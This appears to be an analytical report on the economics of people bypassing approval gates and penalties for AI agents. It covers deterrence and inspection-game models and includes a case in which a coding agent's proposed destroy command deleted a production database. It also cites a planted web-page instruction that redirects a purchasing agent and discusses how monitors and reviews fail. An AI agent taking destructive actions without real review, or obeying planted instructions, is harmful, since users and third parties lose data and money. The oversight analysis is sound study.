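# The economics of bypassing approval gates and penalties for AI systems

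## What approval gates and penalties for AI systems are, and what counts as bypassing them

An approval gate is a point where an AI system must wait for a person or a separate check to approve an action before taking it. Organisations use gates for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files or making payments, because some of those steps are hard or impossible to reverse. Some organisations also penalise skipping a gate. People still skip gates by switching them off, taking the work elsewhere, or clicking "yes" without reading. The economic explanation starts with the fact that skipping saves the person time immediately, while the harm is uncertain, comes later and may fall on somebody else.

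A case from February 2026 has most of these elements. The engineer Alexey Grigorev described it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, in his newsletter alexeyondata. He was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He managed his servers with Terraform, a tool that can list its planned changes before making them. The pause between the two steps is an approval gate, since somebody can read the list and refuse. Grigorev let the agent run both steps. Terraform's record of what already existed was still on his old computer, so the first run began to build duplicates. He stopped it and told the agent to delete them. The agent then proposed a single command to destroy what Terraform had created. He thought its reasoning was sound and let it run. He had not noticed that the agent had loaded an older record, which described the live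 course platform of DataTalks.Club. The command deleted the platform's database, servers and automatic backups.

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it after 24 hours, and he now pays about 10% more for his cloud account. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, lists the platform's users among the victims, though they had no part in the decision. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev put more weight on his choice to delegate the commands at all, which he said "removed the last safety layer". He has since put the gate back. Agents no longer execute commands, and he reads every plan and runs every destructive action himself.

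### Gates, keys and consequences

Gates differ in how often they interrupt and who does the checking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the runtime permission request, a familiar gate in software work, as a question to the practitioner about whether an agent may execute a command, modify a file or reach an external resource. Anthropic's documentation describes several settings for Claude Code. In manual mode, the program pauses before most such actions. In plan mode, the agent may explore but normally cannot edit the user's code until the user approves a written plan. In auto mode, a second AI model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The classifier is still a gate because it can stop an action before it happens. Another mode skips nearly all prompts.

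Few people propose requiring approval for every action an AI system takes. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as permanent deletion or payment, and unusual behaviour, as well as wherever users set their own limits.

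A human-held key is stricter than a permission prompt, which a user can often turn off in the settings. The key is an approval token kept outside the AI system, and an irreversible action cannot run without it. For example, a payment system might release money only after a named officer enters a code, whatever the agent has output. Grigorev's new routine comes close to this. However, a key only guarantees that a person acted, since the officer can enter the code without looking at the payment.

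A consequence mechanism is any arrangement that makes someone worse off when rules are broken, such as a lasting penalty record, a sanction at work, a fine, or liability for damage. Because AI agents are not legal entities, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which links an agent's actions to a person or company much as a licence plate links a car to its driver. The paper notes that the employee who uses the agent could share responsibility with the manager who reviews its actions and the firm that employs both people.

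### Three forms of bypass

Bypassing a gate means removing it, routing work around it, or approving actions without review. Removal includes switching an agent to a mode that doesn't ask for approval, and clicking "always allow" until few actions still need it. Routing around a gate means doing the work by a path the gate doesn't cover. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body, writes in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that most people want to obey an access policy until it keeps them from doing their job, and then they work around it. This claim is based on practitioners' experience, not a measurement, but it attributes workarounds to the burden of complying rather than to bad character. In approval without review, known as rubber-stamping, someone approves an action that nobody has examined, and a log records the approval.

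These differences matter because a bypass can be penalized only if someone notices it. Removing a gate usually leaves a changed setting behind. Routing work around a gate leaves a gap in the records, which only an auditor who knows what should be there can see. A rubber stamp leaves a record that looks the same as a genuine review. IMDA suggests watching for reviewers who almost never reject anything or who answer very fast. Neither sign is conclusive, since most requests may be harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. The 97% approval rate in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is consistent with either careful review or rubber-stamping.

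An organisation can relax a gate without bypassing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) endorses "graduated autonomy", under which an organisation relaxes approval requirements once an agent has demonstrated reliability. This adjusts the gate to match a lower risk, whereas a bypass drops the check without replacing it. A bypass does not have to break a rule (Grigorev had nobody to ask). It is not always a mistake either, because skipping a review that causes long delays and catches very little may leave everyone better off than complying.

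### LaPosta's consequence boundary

Paul LaPosta's *Echo Systems and the Consequence Boundary* (2026) combines keys and penalties in a single rule. An AI system below a threshold called the consequence boundary may advise, but it may not hold irreversible authority without human-held keys. To cross the boundary, a deployed system must show all three of these properties. It must have a stable accountable unit that survives restarts and redeployments, and that the operator cannot recreate just by reloading a prompt or a database. Its constraints must hold when users or operators tempt it to break them. Penalties must leave a record that the operator cannot erase unnoticed. LaPosta treats passing as necessary but not sufficient for delegation, so other controls stay in place even then.

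To test whether a system breaks its constraint when tempted, LaPosta suggests 30 prompts in five framings each, repeated over three restarts, for a total of 450 trials. If a violation has probability v in each trial, the chance of seeing at least one in n trials is 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ. So 450 trials would expose a system that breaks its constraint once in a hundred tries about 99% of the time, but one that breaks it once in a thousand only about 36% of the time. The formula also assumes independent trials, and five wordings of the same prompt are hardly independent. LaPosta calls the numbers provisional and wants more trials where the stakes are higher. To test the penalty record, the tester provokes a clear breach and then tries to delete, roll back or overwrite the resulting penalty. The system passes if the penalty survives and an audit would reveal the tampering.

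Such a record is evidence of a breach, but it acts as a penalty only when something depends on it, such as the system's permission to keep acting or the keyholder's standing with an employer. LaPosta therefore separates technical guarantees, which limit what the system can do, from enforcement through policy, sanctions and liability, which has to apply to people because they still control access and deployment.

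LaPosta expects those people to push back: "Keys slow launches. Teams route around keys. Audit gaps widen." His remedy is for the organisation to monitor for bypasses, trace each one to somebody and penalise it. He would also take the AI system out of the workflow at once while the organisation looks for the root cause. He does not work out the drawbacks of that last step. If reporting a bypass means the whole team loses its tool, colleagues have a reason to keep quiet, and the audit gap could widen further.

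All this remains a prediction, for which LaPosta offers three illustrative cases and no controlled test. In the first, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised. In the second, Mata v. Avianca, a US court imposed sanctions after a lawyer filed invented citations produced with ChatGPT. The third is a general pattern, the rate at which programmers accept a coding assistant's suggestions, which LaPosta reads as a sign of reliance. The two legal cases show people relying on unchecked output and someone being held responsible afterwards. But none of the three cases involves a team bypassing a human-held key, so none is an example of the loop itself. LaPosta also asserts, without figures, that most failures in deployment come from organisational pressure and drift, and he therefore leaves out operators who would maliciously rewrite keys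 and logs. He lists economic analysis "that includes incentives for bypass" as future work.

### Who gains the time and who bears the harm

Grigorev was user, reviewer and manager at once, so he received all of the saving and bore much of the loss. In a larger organisation, different people may hold these roles. The user who runs the agent gains most directly from a bypass, by avoiding the time, delay and attention that proper use of the gate would take. A separate reviewer has to attend to somebody else's task and gains little from its success, yet may take the blame for an approval that turns out badly. Often there is no separate reviewer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, who must pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time.

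A team manager benefits when a launch stays on schedule and may never learn which requests anyone read before approving them. The firm gets the combined savings from requests approved unread, but it also answers to customers, courts and regulators, including under the EU AI Act's requirement of human oversight for high-risk systems. It therefore has more reason than its employees to want the approval gate used properly, but is less able to see whether they use it that way.

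The AI developer designs the gate, chooses its default setting, and sells a product that appeals to customers partly because it interrupts them less. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in deliberate friction and clearer displays, and want the organisations that deploy agents to train overseers and rotate them before their attention fades. Both measures slow the work or cost money, while the loss of the deleted database falls on the customer. People who never used the system can also be affected, and LaPosta names patients, customers and regulated subjects.

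The borne share is the part of the harm that falls on whoever decides to bypass. It tends to be smaller for an employee of a large firm than for a lone engineer with his own servers. LaPosta compares the result to an overused commons, where each team member gets the full benefit of working faster but bears only part of the harm when checking breaks down. He takes his remedies, monitoring and graduated sanctions, from Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources.

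### How common gates are

Most agent products have gates of some kind. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen of them (71%) had runtime approval. Sixteen let someone limit the files, tools or networks the agent could reach, and fourteen let someone write rules for its behaviour. Most of the approval systems paused for approval at individual commands or calls, though Devin, a coding agent, had one checkpoint for the whole plan and another for the finished code.

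Many of the same products included ways to reduce the number of approval requests. Some remembered an "always allow" choice, some let one permission cover a whole session, and a few had a mode that skipped every approval. The most common arrangement let permissions widen during a session but not narrow again.

Wang and colleagues worked from public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports, so their count shows which products ship a gate but not how many users keep it on. The count also covers only one point in time. In April they wrote that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. In August Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code, so a classifier now decides most cases. The program returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A new count would have to distinguish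 between approval by people and approval by software.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

A direct test of LaPosta's loop would follow many teams before and after they adopted keys, and record launches, workarounds and gaps in the logs. Without such a test, the evidence is piecemeal. An economic model can predict the direction in which a slower gate or a larger penalty should change behaviour, and when a penalty has no effect, such as when the offender has too little money to pay it. The size of the effect has to be estimated from other evidence.

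Experiments can measure how often a reviewer stops dangerous requests, because the researcher knows which requests were dangerous. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. But the testers were not working on their own code, and a wrong approval could not hurt them. Usage records come from real work, where a wrong approval can do harm. They show how often people approve requests or switch a gate off, but not whether people read what they approved. The records can also be selective. Anthropic's comparison of harm in real sessions covered only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data.

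Researchers have to ask people to learn their reasons. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny varied with trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. People do not always describe their own checking accurately, and the same researchers cite an eye-tracking study that found a gap between what code reviewers intended and what they did. Court and regulatory records show who paid, how much and for what, but they cover only breaches that somebody detected and pursued, so they cannot alone establish the odds of getting caught. Case reports like Grigorev's give the order of events and the thinking at each step, but they cannot show how often such failures happen, because people rarely write about the times they did not read a plan and nothing went wrong.

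## A model of one decision to bypass a gate

Economists explain rule-breaking with the same tools they use for other choices. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Gary Becker assumed that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. On this view, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, but not necessarily in character. The theory covers tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, so it extends easily to an office rule about approvals. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the training of AI systems and treats the AI as the potential offender, whereas at an approval gate the potential offender is a person.

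### The private and social conditions

The model uses seven quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| c | Compliance cost: the time, delay and attention that proper review takes | $2 |
| q | Error rate: the chance that an action sent to the gate is harmful | 1 in 10,000 |
| H | Total harm if a harmful action goes ahead | $50,000 |
| d | Catch rate: the share of harmful actions that review stops | 1, then 0.136 |
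| s | Borne share: the part of the harm that falls on the actor | 10% |
| p | Chance that someone detects and punishes a bypass | 1% |
| F | Cost of the punishment to the actor | derived below |

An actor who reviews a request properly pays c. Review misses some harmful actions, so the actor also bears an average loss of q·(1 − d)·s·H. Bypassing saves c, but then every harmful action goes ahead, which costs the actor q·s·H on average, and there is an expected penalty of p·F on top. Comparing the two totals gives the private condition. The actor does better by bypassing when

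c > q·d·s·H + p·F

For society the borne share doesn't matter, because a loss counts whoever bears it. A fine drops out as well, since it only moves money from the offender to whoever collects it. The gate is worth using when

q·d·H > c

Suppose there is no penalty. If c is below q·d·s·H, the actor complies out of self-interest. If c is between q·d·s·H and q·d·H, the actor bypasses a gate that was worth using, which is harmful bypass. If c is above q·d·H, review costs more than the harm it prevents, and skipping it is efficient bypass. A penalty narrows the range of harmful bypass by making the actor comply at higher values of c. Harmful bypass disappears once p·F reaches (1 − s)·q·d·H, the part of the preventable harm that falls on other people. If the penalty rises further, the actor starts to comply with gates that cost more than they save.

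The idea of an efficient offence comes from Becker, who asked how many offences a society should permit and calculated the net damage to society as the harm to victims minus the offender's gain. When a gate is bypassed, the gain is the reviewer's saved time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe a counterpart to harmful bypass in the wider economy. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, they argue that AI work is getting cheaper much faster than human checking, so deploying unverified systems becomes rational for those who deploy them, while other people carry the risk.

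### A worked example

Suppose an engineer earning $80 an hour needs 90 seconds to review a request, so the cost of review, c, is $2. One request in 10,000 is harmful and would cost $50,000, which makes the average harm per request $5. If review catches every harmful request, the gate saves society an average of $5 per request at a cost of $2. The engineer bears only a tenth of the harm, so review is worth $0.50 to the engineer but still costs $2, and without a penalty the engineer bypasses the gate.

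To change that, the expected penalty has to make up the missing $1.50. The penalty must be $150 if the organisation detects 1% of bypasses, but only $15 if it detects 10%. Increasing the share of the harm that the engineer bears would also work. An engineer who bore 40% of the harm would have $2 at stake in each request and would need no penalty.

The $150 penalty works only for this engineer and this kind of request. If a harder request took three minutes, c would be $4, and review would still be worth doing because it saves $5. But the engineer would gain only $2 from reviewing it, $0.50 in avoided harm and $1.50 in avoided penalty, and would bypass the gate. An expected penalty of $4.50, or $450 at 1% detection, equals the harm that falls on others. With that penalty, the engineer reviews exactly those requests for which review saves society more than it costs.

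All this assumes that review works. In one experiment on approval, reviewers caught only 13.6% of the harmful actions. At that rate the gate prevents $0.68 of harm per request for the same $2 of time, so every proper review loses $1.32. The $150 penalty would not make engineers comply, because their incentives to comply add up to only $1.57. A $200 penalty would, but it would enforce reviews that lose the organisation money. The gate breaks even at a catch rate of 40%. At 13.6%, it would still be worth its cost if a review took 30 seconds or if the possible harm were $500,000. An organisation that discovers widespread bypassing therefore needs to know how much its reviews catch before it decides whether to punish anyone.

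The example also treats each request separately, although one error can spread through many actions. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe an imaginary purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a planted instruction to ignore a rival's prices. The agent then places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. To represent this, they write the average cost per action as

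T(a) = c·(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + g·a)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, h is the expected harm of one such action, and g measures how far errors spread. (The letters c and g replace the book's own symbols.) If errors don't spread, the organisation should review everything when h is greater than the review cost c and nothing when it is smaller. If they do spread, the cheapest unreviewed share is (c − h)/(2gh), provided that this is between 0 and 1. With h at $0.60, c at $2 and g at 1.5, the organisation should leave 78% of actions unreviewed and check 22%. Comparing h with c one request at a time would lead it to check none. The formula assumes that review catches every error, and nobody has estimated its parameters from a real deployment, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge. It does show that fewer actions can efficiently bypass review when errors spread.

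### Large penalties and frequent ones

Both conditions treat a 1% chance of losing $150 as equal to a 10% chance of losing $15, which is true only for people who are neutral about risk. In Becker's analysis, people who dislike risk respond more to a larger punishment, and people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of getting caught. If offenders are neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few very heavily, because detection costs money and a higher fine costs almost nothing.

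Becker suggested one obstacle, that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is harsh. Companies have a similar problem. *“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) mentions a firm that publicly makes any breach of its principal security rules grounds for instant dismissal. According to a then unpublished study in which one of the three took part, the firm would have to dismiss half its workforce every month if it enforced this policy. Its stated F is enormous, but its p must be close to zero, and employees presumably know it. Dismissal also differs from a fine because the firm loses a worker and nobody receives anything in return. In Becker's terms, this loss is a social cost of the punishment, and it should be counted among the costs of the gate.

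The model takes p as given. In practice somebody has to do the detecting, and inspectors respond to incentives too.

### Rubber-stamping as a third choice

An engineer facing a gate normally has three options, rather than the two considered so far: review the request, approve it unread, or remove the gate. Suppose clicking "approve" takes three seconds, worth about $0.07, and review would catch every harmful action. Suppose also the organisation searches its logs for actions with no approval, finds 1% of them and charges $150 for each one it finds, but doesn't check whether anyone read the requests they approved.

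| Choice | Time | Engineer's share of preventable harm | Expected penalty | Total cost to the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | $2.00 | $0 | $0 | $2.00 |
| Rubber-stamp | $0.07 | $0.50 | $0 | $0.57 |
| Remove the gate | $0 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $2.00 |

The penalty was large enough that reviewing costs the engineer no more than removing the gate, but rubber-stamping costs less than a third as much as either, so the engineer rubber-stamps. Multiplying the penalty by ten would make removal even less attractive without changing the difference in cost between reviewing and rubber-stamping. With no penalty, removing the gate is the cheapest option because it saves the seven cents it costs to click. Any expected penalty above seven cents, or $7 at 1% detection, makes rubber-stamping cheaper than removal.

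Society gains nothing from that move, because the same harmful actions go ahead and the engineer now spends three seconds on each request. The organisation may be worse off, because its log shows full compliance and it can no longer tell that the gate has stopped working. Darapaneni and colleagues call this pattern compliance theatre, one of their "governance traps", in which audits pass while the harm continues. Becker's theory would predict the shift, since the number of offences of one kind depends partly on the punishments for competing offences. Becker cited a 1965 study by Smigel as evidence that criminals substitute between crimes.

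To make reviewing the cheapest choice, the organisation has to penalise rubber-stamping itself. In the example, the expected penalty has to be at least $1.43. Unread approvals are harder to detect than missing ones. If the organisation can prove only one case in a thousand, the penalty for each proven case must be about $1,430.

It could instead wait until a harmful action occurs and penalise whoever approved it, without having to judge who read what. Since only one request in 10,000 is harmful, the penalty would have to be about $14,300, which some employees could not pay. The penalty would also fall on careful reviewers whenever they missed something.

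A signed approval might discourage rubber-stamping without any formal penalty, because it ties the approver's name to any resulting harm. This raises s, the share of the harm that the approver bears. In the example, s would have to rise from 10% to about 39% before the engineer preferred to read what they were approving.

### How much effort a reviewer makes

A reviewer can also skim, which falls between reviewing fully and rubber-stamping. At $80 an hour, each extra second of attention costs about 2.2 cents. The engineer has $0.50 at stake in each request, so an extra second is worthwhile to the engineer only if it raises the catch rate by at least 4.4 percentage points. Society has $5 at stake, so it would want the engineer to continue as long as each second added at least 0.44 points. The engineer therefore stops too early, even if everyone agrees that the request deserved a look.

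The gap widens as the AI improves. If only one request in 100,000 were harmful, an extra second of review would have to add 44 points to be worth the engineer's time. Part of this decline in effort is efficient, because a full 90-second review would then prevent only $0.50 of harm at a cost of $2. The decline becomes dangerous if the organisation responds to the better AI by giving it more authority, so that H rises while reviewers read less.

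Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, find the same decline in a model of an employer, a worker and an AI. Somebody has to choose among several projects of unknown value. The worker spends effort to learn the value of every project and succeeds with probability e. The AI succeeds with probability E, without effort, so E measures its quality. A worker who has the final say picks a personal favourite if the search succeeds and otherwise accepts the AI's recommendation. That recommendation serves the employer's interest and gives the worker only a fraction β of what the favourite would.

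The worker adds effort until the cost of a little more equals the gain from it. If the worker has the final say, that gain is (1 − E·β)·b, where b is the value of the favourite project to the worker. If the AI has the final say, the worker's findings matter only when the AI has found nothing, and the gain falls to (1 − E)·b. In both cases effort drops as the AI's success rate, E, rises, which Athey and colleagues call the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". For example, if b is 1, β is 0.8 and the cost of effort e is e²/2, raising the AI's success rate from 50% to 90% cuts the worker's effort from 0.60 to 0.28 when the worker has the final say, and from 0.50 to 0.10 when the AI has it.

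An employer may therefore prefer a worse AI. In the paper's simple case, the AI has the final say and the employer values the worker's favourite project as highly as its own. An AI that succeeds half the time then leaves the employer with three quarters of what it would get with no AI, because the worker makes less effort and the resulting loss is larger than what the AI adds. This result is extreme because the same assumptions imply that a worker without an AI always finds the best project. More generally, a better AI always benefits the employer if the worker and employer want very different things, or if the worker's effort doesn't respond much to the AI's quality. Otherwise the employer may limit the AI's reliability, or even choose an AI whose recommendations the worker dislikes, to keep the worker searching.

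The model fits an approval gate imperfectly. Its worker looks for a better option, while a reviewer looks for a dangerous one, and an AI that fails in the basic model just finds nothing. In both cases, though, effort depends on how often it changes the outcome, so a reviewer whose refusal is final has more reason to read than one whose objections somebody else can ignore.

### When ignoring the gate is reasonable

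The same argument arose earlier in computer security. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that users were right to choose weak passwords and click through warnings, behavior usually blamed on laziness or ignorance. Security advice is worth following only if its burden on the user is less than Δp·H, where Δp is the reduction in the user's chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm to a victim. At a gate, q·d takes the place of Δp, so this is the same as the social condition.

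Herley's figures for phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving away a password, show how demanding the condition is. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year. If each victim lost ten hours sorting it out, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per user per year. Someone who spent a minute a day inspecting web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, 164 times the average loss from the attack. He put US phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each person online, and banks generally refunded the victims, so users bore almost none of the loss. Heeding browser warnings about a site's security certificate was even less worthwhile. As far as he could determine, every warning that users saw was a false alarm, and he knew of no case in which one had saved anyone from harm.

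This makes ignoring most of the advice he examined a case of efficient bypass. The conclusion doesn't transfer automatically to AI agents, because deleting one database can do far more harm than the loss of ten hours. Herley also complained that hardly any data existed on how often attacks succeeded, which limits his own estimates too. He treated the victimisation rate as fixed, although attackers might try harder if nobody checked anything. Similarly, people might plant more instructions for agents on web pages if reviewers stopped reading, although the agents' own accidental mistakes wouldn't increase.

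Herley also argued that the burden adds up. Each rule may seem like a small demand to the person who writes it, but the users are the ones who spend time following it, and together the rules demand more than anyone can give. He compared the rule writers to villagers overgrazing a common pasture. LaPosta used the commons to describe team members who neglect their checks, but in Herley's comparison the people who design the checks overuse the shared resource, which is the users' time.

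Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) had already named this limit in *The Compliance Budget*. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed what they would gain or lose themselves and what they thought the company would. The paper recommends managing employees' willingness to comply like a financial budget, because it can limit how well security measures work. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides summarising the research, adds that the perceived burden of a task matters more than the measurable burden, and that the perceived burden accumulates from one task to the next.

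In the model, this means c grows during the day. Suppose the engineer's reasons to review a request are worth $3.50. The first review of the day feels like a $2 task, and each later one feels ten cents more expensive than the one before, although every review takes 90 seconds. The engineer reviews 16 requests and bypasses the rest. If the first ten concerned trivial file edits, they used up attention the engineer needed for a later request to delete a database. So a gate that catches nothing wastes 90 seconds and also lowers compliance at the gates that matter. Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest this mechanism, but not to show how fast c rises.

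### The same calculation for a firm

Darapaneni and colleagues set out a similar comparison for a firm deciding whether to obey India's data protection law. Complying costs the firm 10 crore rupees a year (a crore is ten million). If it doesn't comply, it risks a fine of 250 crore, the legal maximum for inadequate safeguards, and a loss of reputation worth 100 crore. Let ρ be the chance that a breach occurs and that the regulator detects and punishes it. The firm should comply when 10 is less than ρ·(250 + 100), which means when ρ is above 10/350, or about 0.029. At the book's illustrative value for ρ, 0.15, the expected cost of not complying is 52.5 crore, about five times the cost of compliance.

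They conclude that the fines are already large enough and that the regulator's ability to detect breaches is what matters. But ρ combines the probability of a breach with the probability that the regulator detects and punishes it, so 0.029 may be harder to reach than it sounds. If a careless firm has a breach in one year out of five, the regulator must detect and punish about 14% of breaches. If it has one every twenty years, the figure is 57%. The calculation also uses the maximum fine. With a more typical fine of, say, 25 crore, the threshold rises to 0.08. The model also assumes that a compliant firm never pays anything, although real safeguards sometimes fail. All the inputs are illustrative, so the threshold is not an estimate of how Indian firms behave.

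A firm's decision to comply also does not determine what its employees do. A fine of 250 crore gives the firm a strong reason to install approval gates, but the engineer at the gate still compares $2 of time with $0.50 of harm and whatever penalty the firm passes down. If the regulator asks only for evidence that approvals took place, the firm can satisfy it with a log of approvals given without real review.

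### Habit and inattention

People rarely do this arithmetic. Becker said that his approach required neither perfect knowledge nor "lightning-fast calculation". It does require people to respond to costs and benefits, and some evidence suggests that they do. Kirlappos and colleagues drew on 126 interviews at a large energy company and a survey with 1,256 responses. In one survey scenario, a team with a deadline needed restricted files, and getting access would take about a week. The most common choice, at 32.6%, was to email the whole archive to everyone in the group. The people who chose it rated it the second most serious breach of the options. Most of those who commented described missing the deadline as a definite and severe loss, and the security risk as a potential one. Their reasoning resembles comparing c with q·s·H, although the choice was hypothetical.

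The same research shows that people often get the quantities wrong. Employees thought that deleting files from a memory stick made them unrecoverable, and that a Windows password protected the data on a lost laptop. Other employees had no choice, because the encrypted drives the company supplied were too small for the files. Mistaken beliefs probably mattered in the DataTalks.Club case as well. Grigorev bore much of the loss himself, so the model would predict careful review, but he thought q was much lower than it was.

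Experience does little to correct such beliefs when harm is rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, about 90% of people who have handled 1,000 requests will never have seen a harmful one, and many of them will conclude that the risk is zero. Herley cites research by Sunshine and colleagues in which repeated false alarms effectively trained users to ignore certificate warnings. This could be habit, or it could be a sensible response to warnings that were always false. To tell which, a researcher would have to raise the stakes, keep the effort of checking the same, and see whether users start reading the warnings again, which they would do only if they were weighing the risk.

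Inattention can also be rational. Darapaneni and colleagues use this idea, from the economist Christopher Sims, to explain why people don't read privacy notices. Attention is scarce, the notice is long, and any harm is uncertain and far off. With approval requests, the reviewer also has to read part of each one to find out whether it deserves reading, so it may take less effort to decide once how to handle them all. An engineer with 100 requests a day could spend two and a half hours reviewing them, worth $200, to avoid $50 of expected harm to himself. Instead, he adopts a rule of approving everything and seldom thinks about it again. The private condition then describes his choice of the rule, and later changes in the penalty have no effect until something makes him reconsider.

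This is a reason to prefer frequent small penalties to rare large ones. An engineer who bypasses 100 requests a day at 1% detection gets caught about once a day and pays $150. With a penalty of $150,000 and detection at one in 100,000, the expected cost is the same, but he would go about 1,000 working days between penalties and might never learn that the organisation was checking. In the early estimates that Becker cited, from US state data on seven serious crimes, the probability of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the punishment. He inferred that offenders like risk, but offenders who ignore punishments they have never seen would produce the same pattern.

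## Models in which the inspector also chooses

The chance of detecting a bypass, which this report has so far treated as fixed, depends on how often somebody checks. An inspector who keeps finding nothing will check less often, and engineers who notice will bypass the gate more often. An inspection game models this situation, with one side choosing whether to break a rule and the other choosing whether to pay for an inspection.

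### The inspection game

In the worked example, the engineer gains $1.50 from a bypass after subtracting their own share of the harm. Here g denotes this gain, not the spread of errors as it did earlier. The penalty F is $150. Checking one request takes $5 worth of the inspector's time, denoted k, and the inspector always recognises a bypass. Each catch earns the inspector a reward R of $50, perhaps as a bonus or credit towards promotion. Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own.

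| | Inspector checks | Inspector doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer bypasses | Engineer: g − F = −$148.50; inspector: R − k = $45 | Engineer: g = $1.50; inspector: $0 |
| Engineer complies | Engineer: $0; inspector: −k = −$5 | Engineer: $0; inspector: $0 |

If the inspector never checks, the engineer bypasses the gate. Each check would then earn the inspector $45, so the inspector starts checking everything. The engineer responds by complying. Each check now costs the inspector $5 and catches nothing, so the inspector stops, and the engineer goes back to bypassing. In every cell of the table, one of the two would gain by switching, so the game has no equilibrium in which each side always does the same thing.

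It does have one in which both sides are unpredictable. Suppose the engineer bypasses a share x of requests. A check then earns the inspector x·R on average and costs k. The inspector will check some requests and leave others only if these amounts are equal, which gives

x = k/R = 5/50 = 10%

Now suppose the inspector checks a share y of requests. A bypass gains the engineer g and costs y·F on average, so the engineer is indifferent when

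y = g/F = 1.50/150 = 1%

At these rates, neither side can do better by changing its own rate. The 1% matches the earlier example, but now it results from the inspector's choices. One request in ten still goes through without review.

If the organisation doubles the penalty to $300, the inspection rate halves to 0.5% and the bypass rate stays at 10%. Engineers may well bypass less at first, but inspectors then find fewer bypasses and check less often, so engineers go back to bypassing as often as before.

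### The paradox of penalties

Tsebelis (1989) derived this result, the paradox of penalties, in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, using the example of drivers who may speed and police who may patrol. He compared the drivers with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Police respond to how many people speed, whereas rain doesn't become more likely when people leave their umbrellas at home. He called the mistake of treating police like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, and counted Becker's theory of crime as an example.

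Making compliance more attractive has the same problem. Suppose a better display cuts the cost of a review from $2 to $1.25, so that an engineer gains only $0.75 by bypassing the review. Inspectors can then check half as often. Engineers who review save time, but the bypass rate remains 10%.

The bypass rate does respond to the inspector's costs and rewards. Better logs that halve the cost of a check would lower it to 5%, as would a reward of $100. Tsebelis concluded that if the aim is less deviant behaviour, "the payoffs to be modified are those of the monitoring agency." He applied the argument to regulated firms and to managers supervising subordinates. A heavier penalty still helps managers because it reduces the monitoring they need to do.

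Inspectors' rewards matter most when they are very small. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) shows that if an inspection costs more than catching a violator is worth to the agency, the agency never inspects and people spend nothing on compliance, whatever the fine. Some organisations are probably in this position, because a security officer who proves that a colleague approved a request without reading it may get no bonus and may lose the colleague's friendship.

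Tsebelis supported the theory with a 1978 review by Nagin, who found the evidence too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. The review gives the theory little support, because poor data would have led Nagin to the same conclusion even if penalties did deter crime. Laboratory experiments, including *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015), have since tested inspection games directly.

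### When people adapt instead of calculating

Few engineers or inspectors would solve these equations, but Tsebelis argued that people who switch to whatever has worked better for them would end up at the same rates. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. In this model, the rates never settle in very large populations. Crime rises, inspections rise in response, crime falls, inspections fall, and the cycle repeats. Averaged over a cycle, the crime rate is still k/R, but a very large penalty makes the swings wider, and at the peak nearly everyone may be breaking the rule.

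Small populations behave differently because chance can wipe out a strategy when few people are using it. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, with half the citizens starting as offenders and half the inspectors starting as active. Crime almost always died out when the penalty was either very large or barely larger than the gain from crime, and it survived most often in between. Penalties therefore affect crime in small populations, but they would be hard to set.

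In the model, bypassing never returns once it has disappeared, because people learn only by imitation and have nobody left to copy. In an office, a new employee with a deadline can quickly reinvent it. In the same model, when inspectors are very scarce relative to citizens, the penalty has no effect on the outcome. If the crime rate then starts below k/R, crime tends to take over, because inspectors find too little to justify their work and stop inspecting. An organisation with a good compliance record might cut its audits for the same reason, which could allow bypassing to spread.

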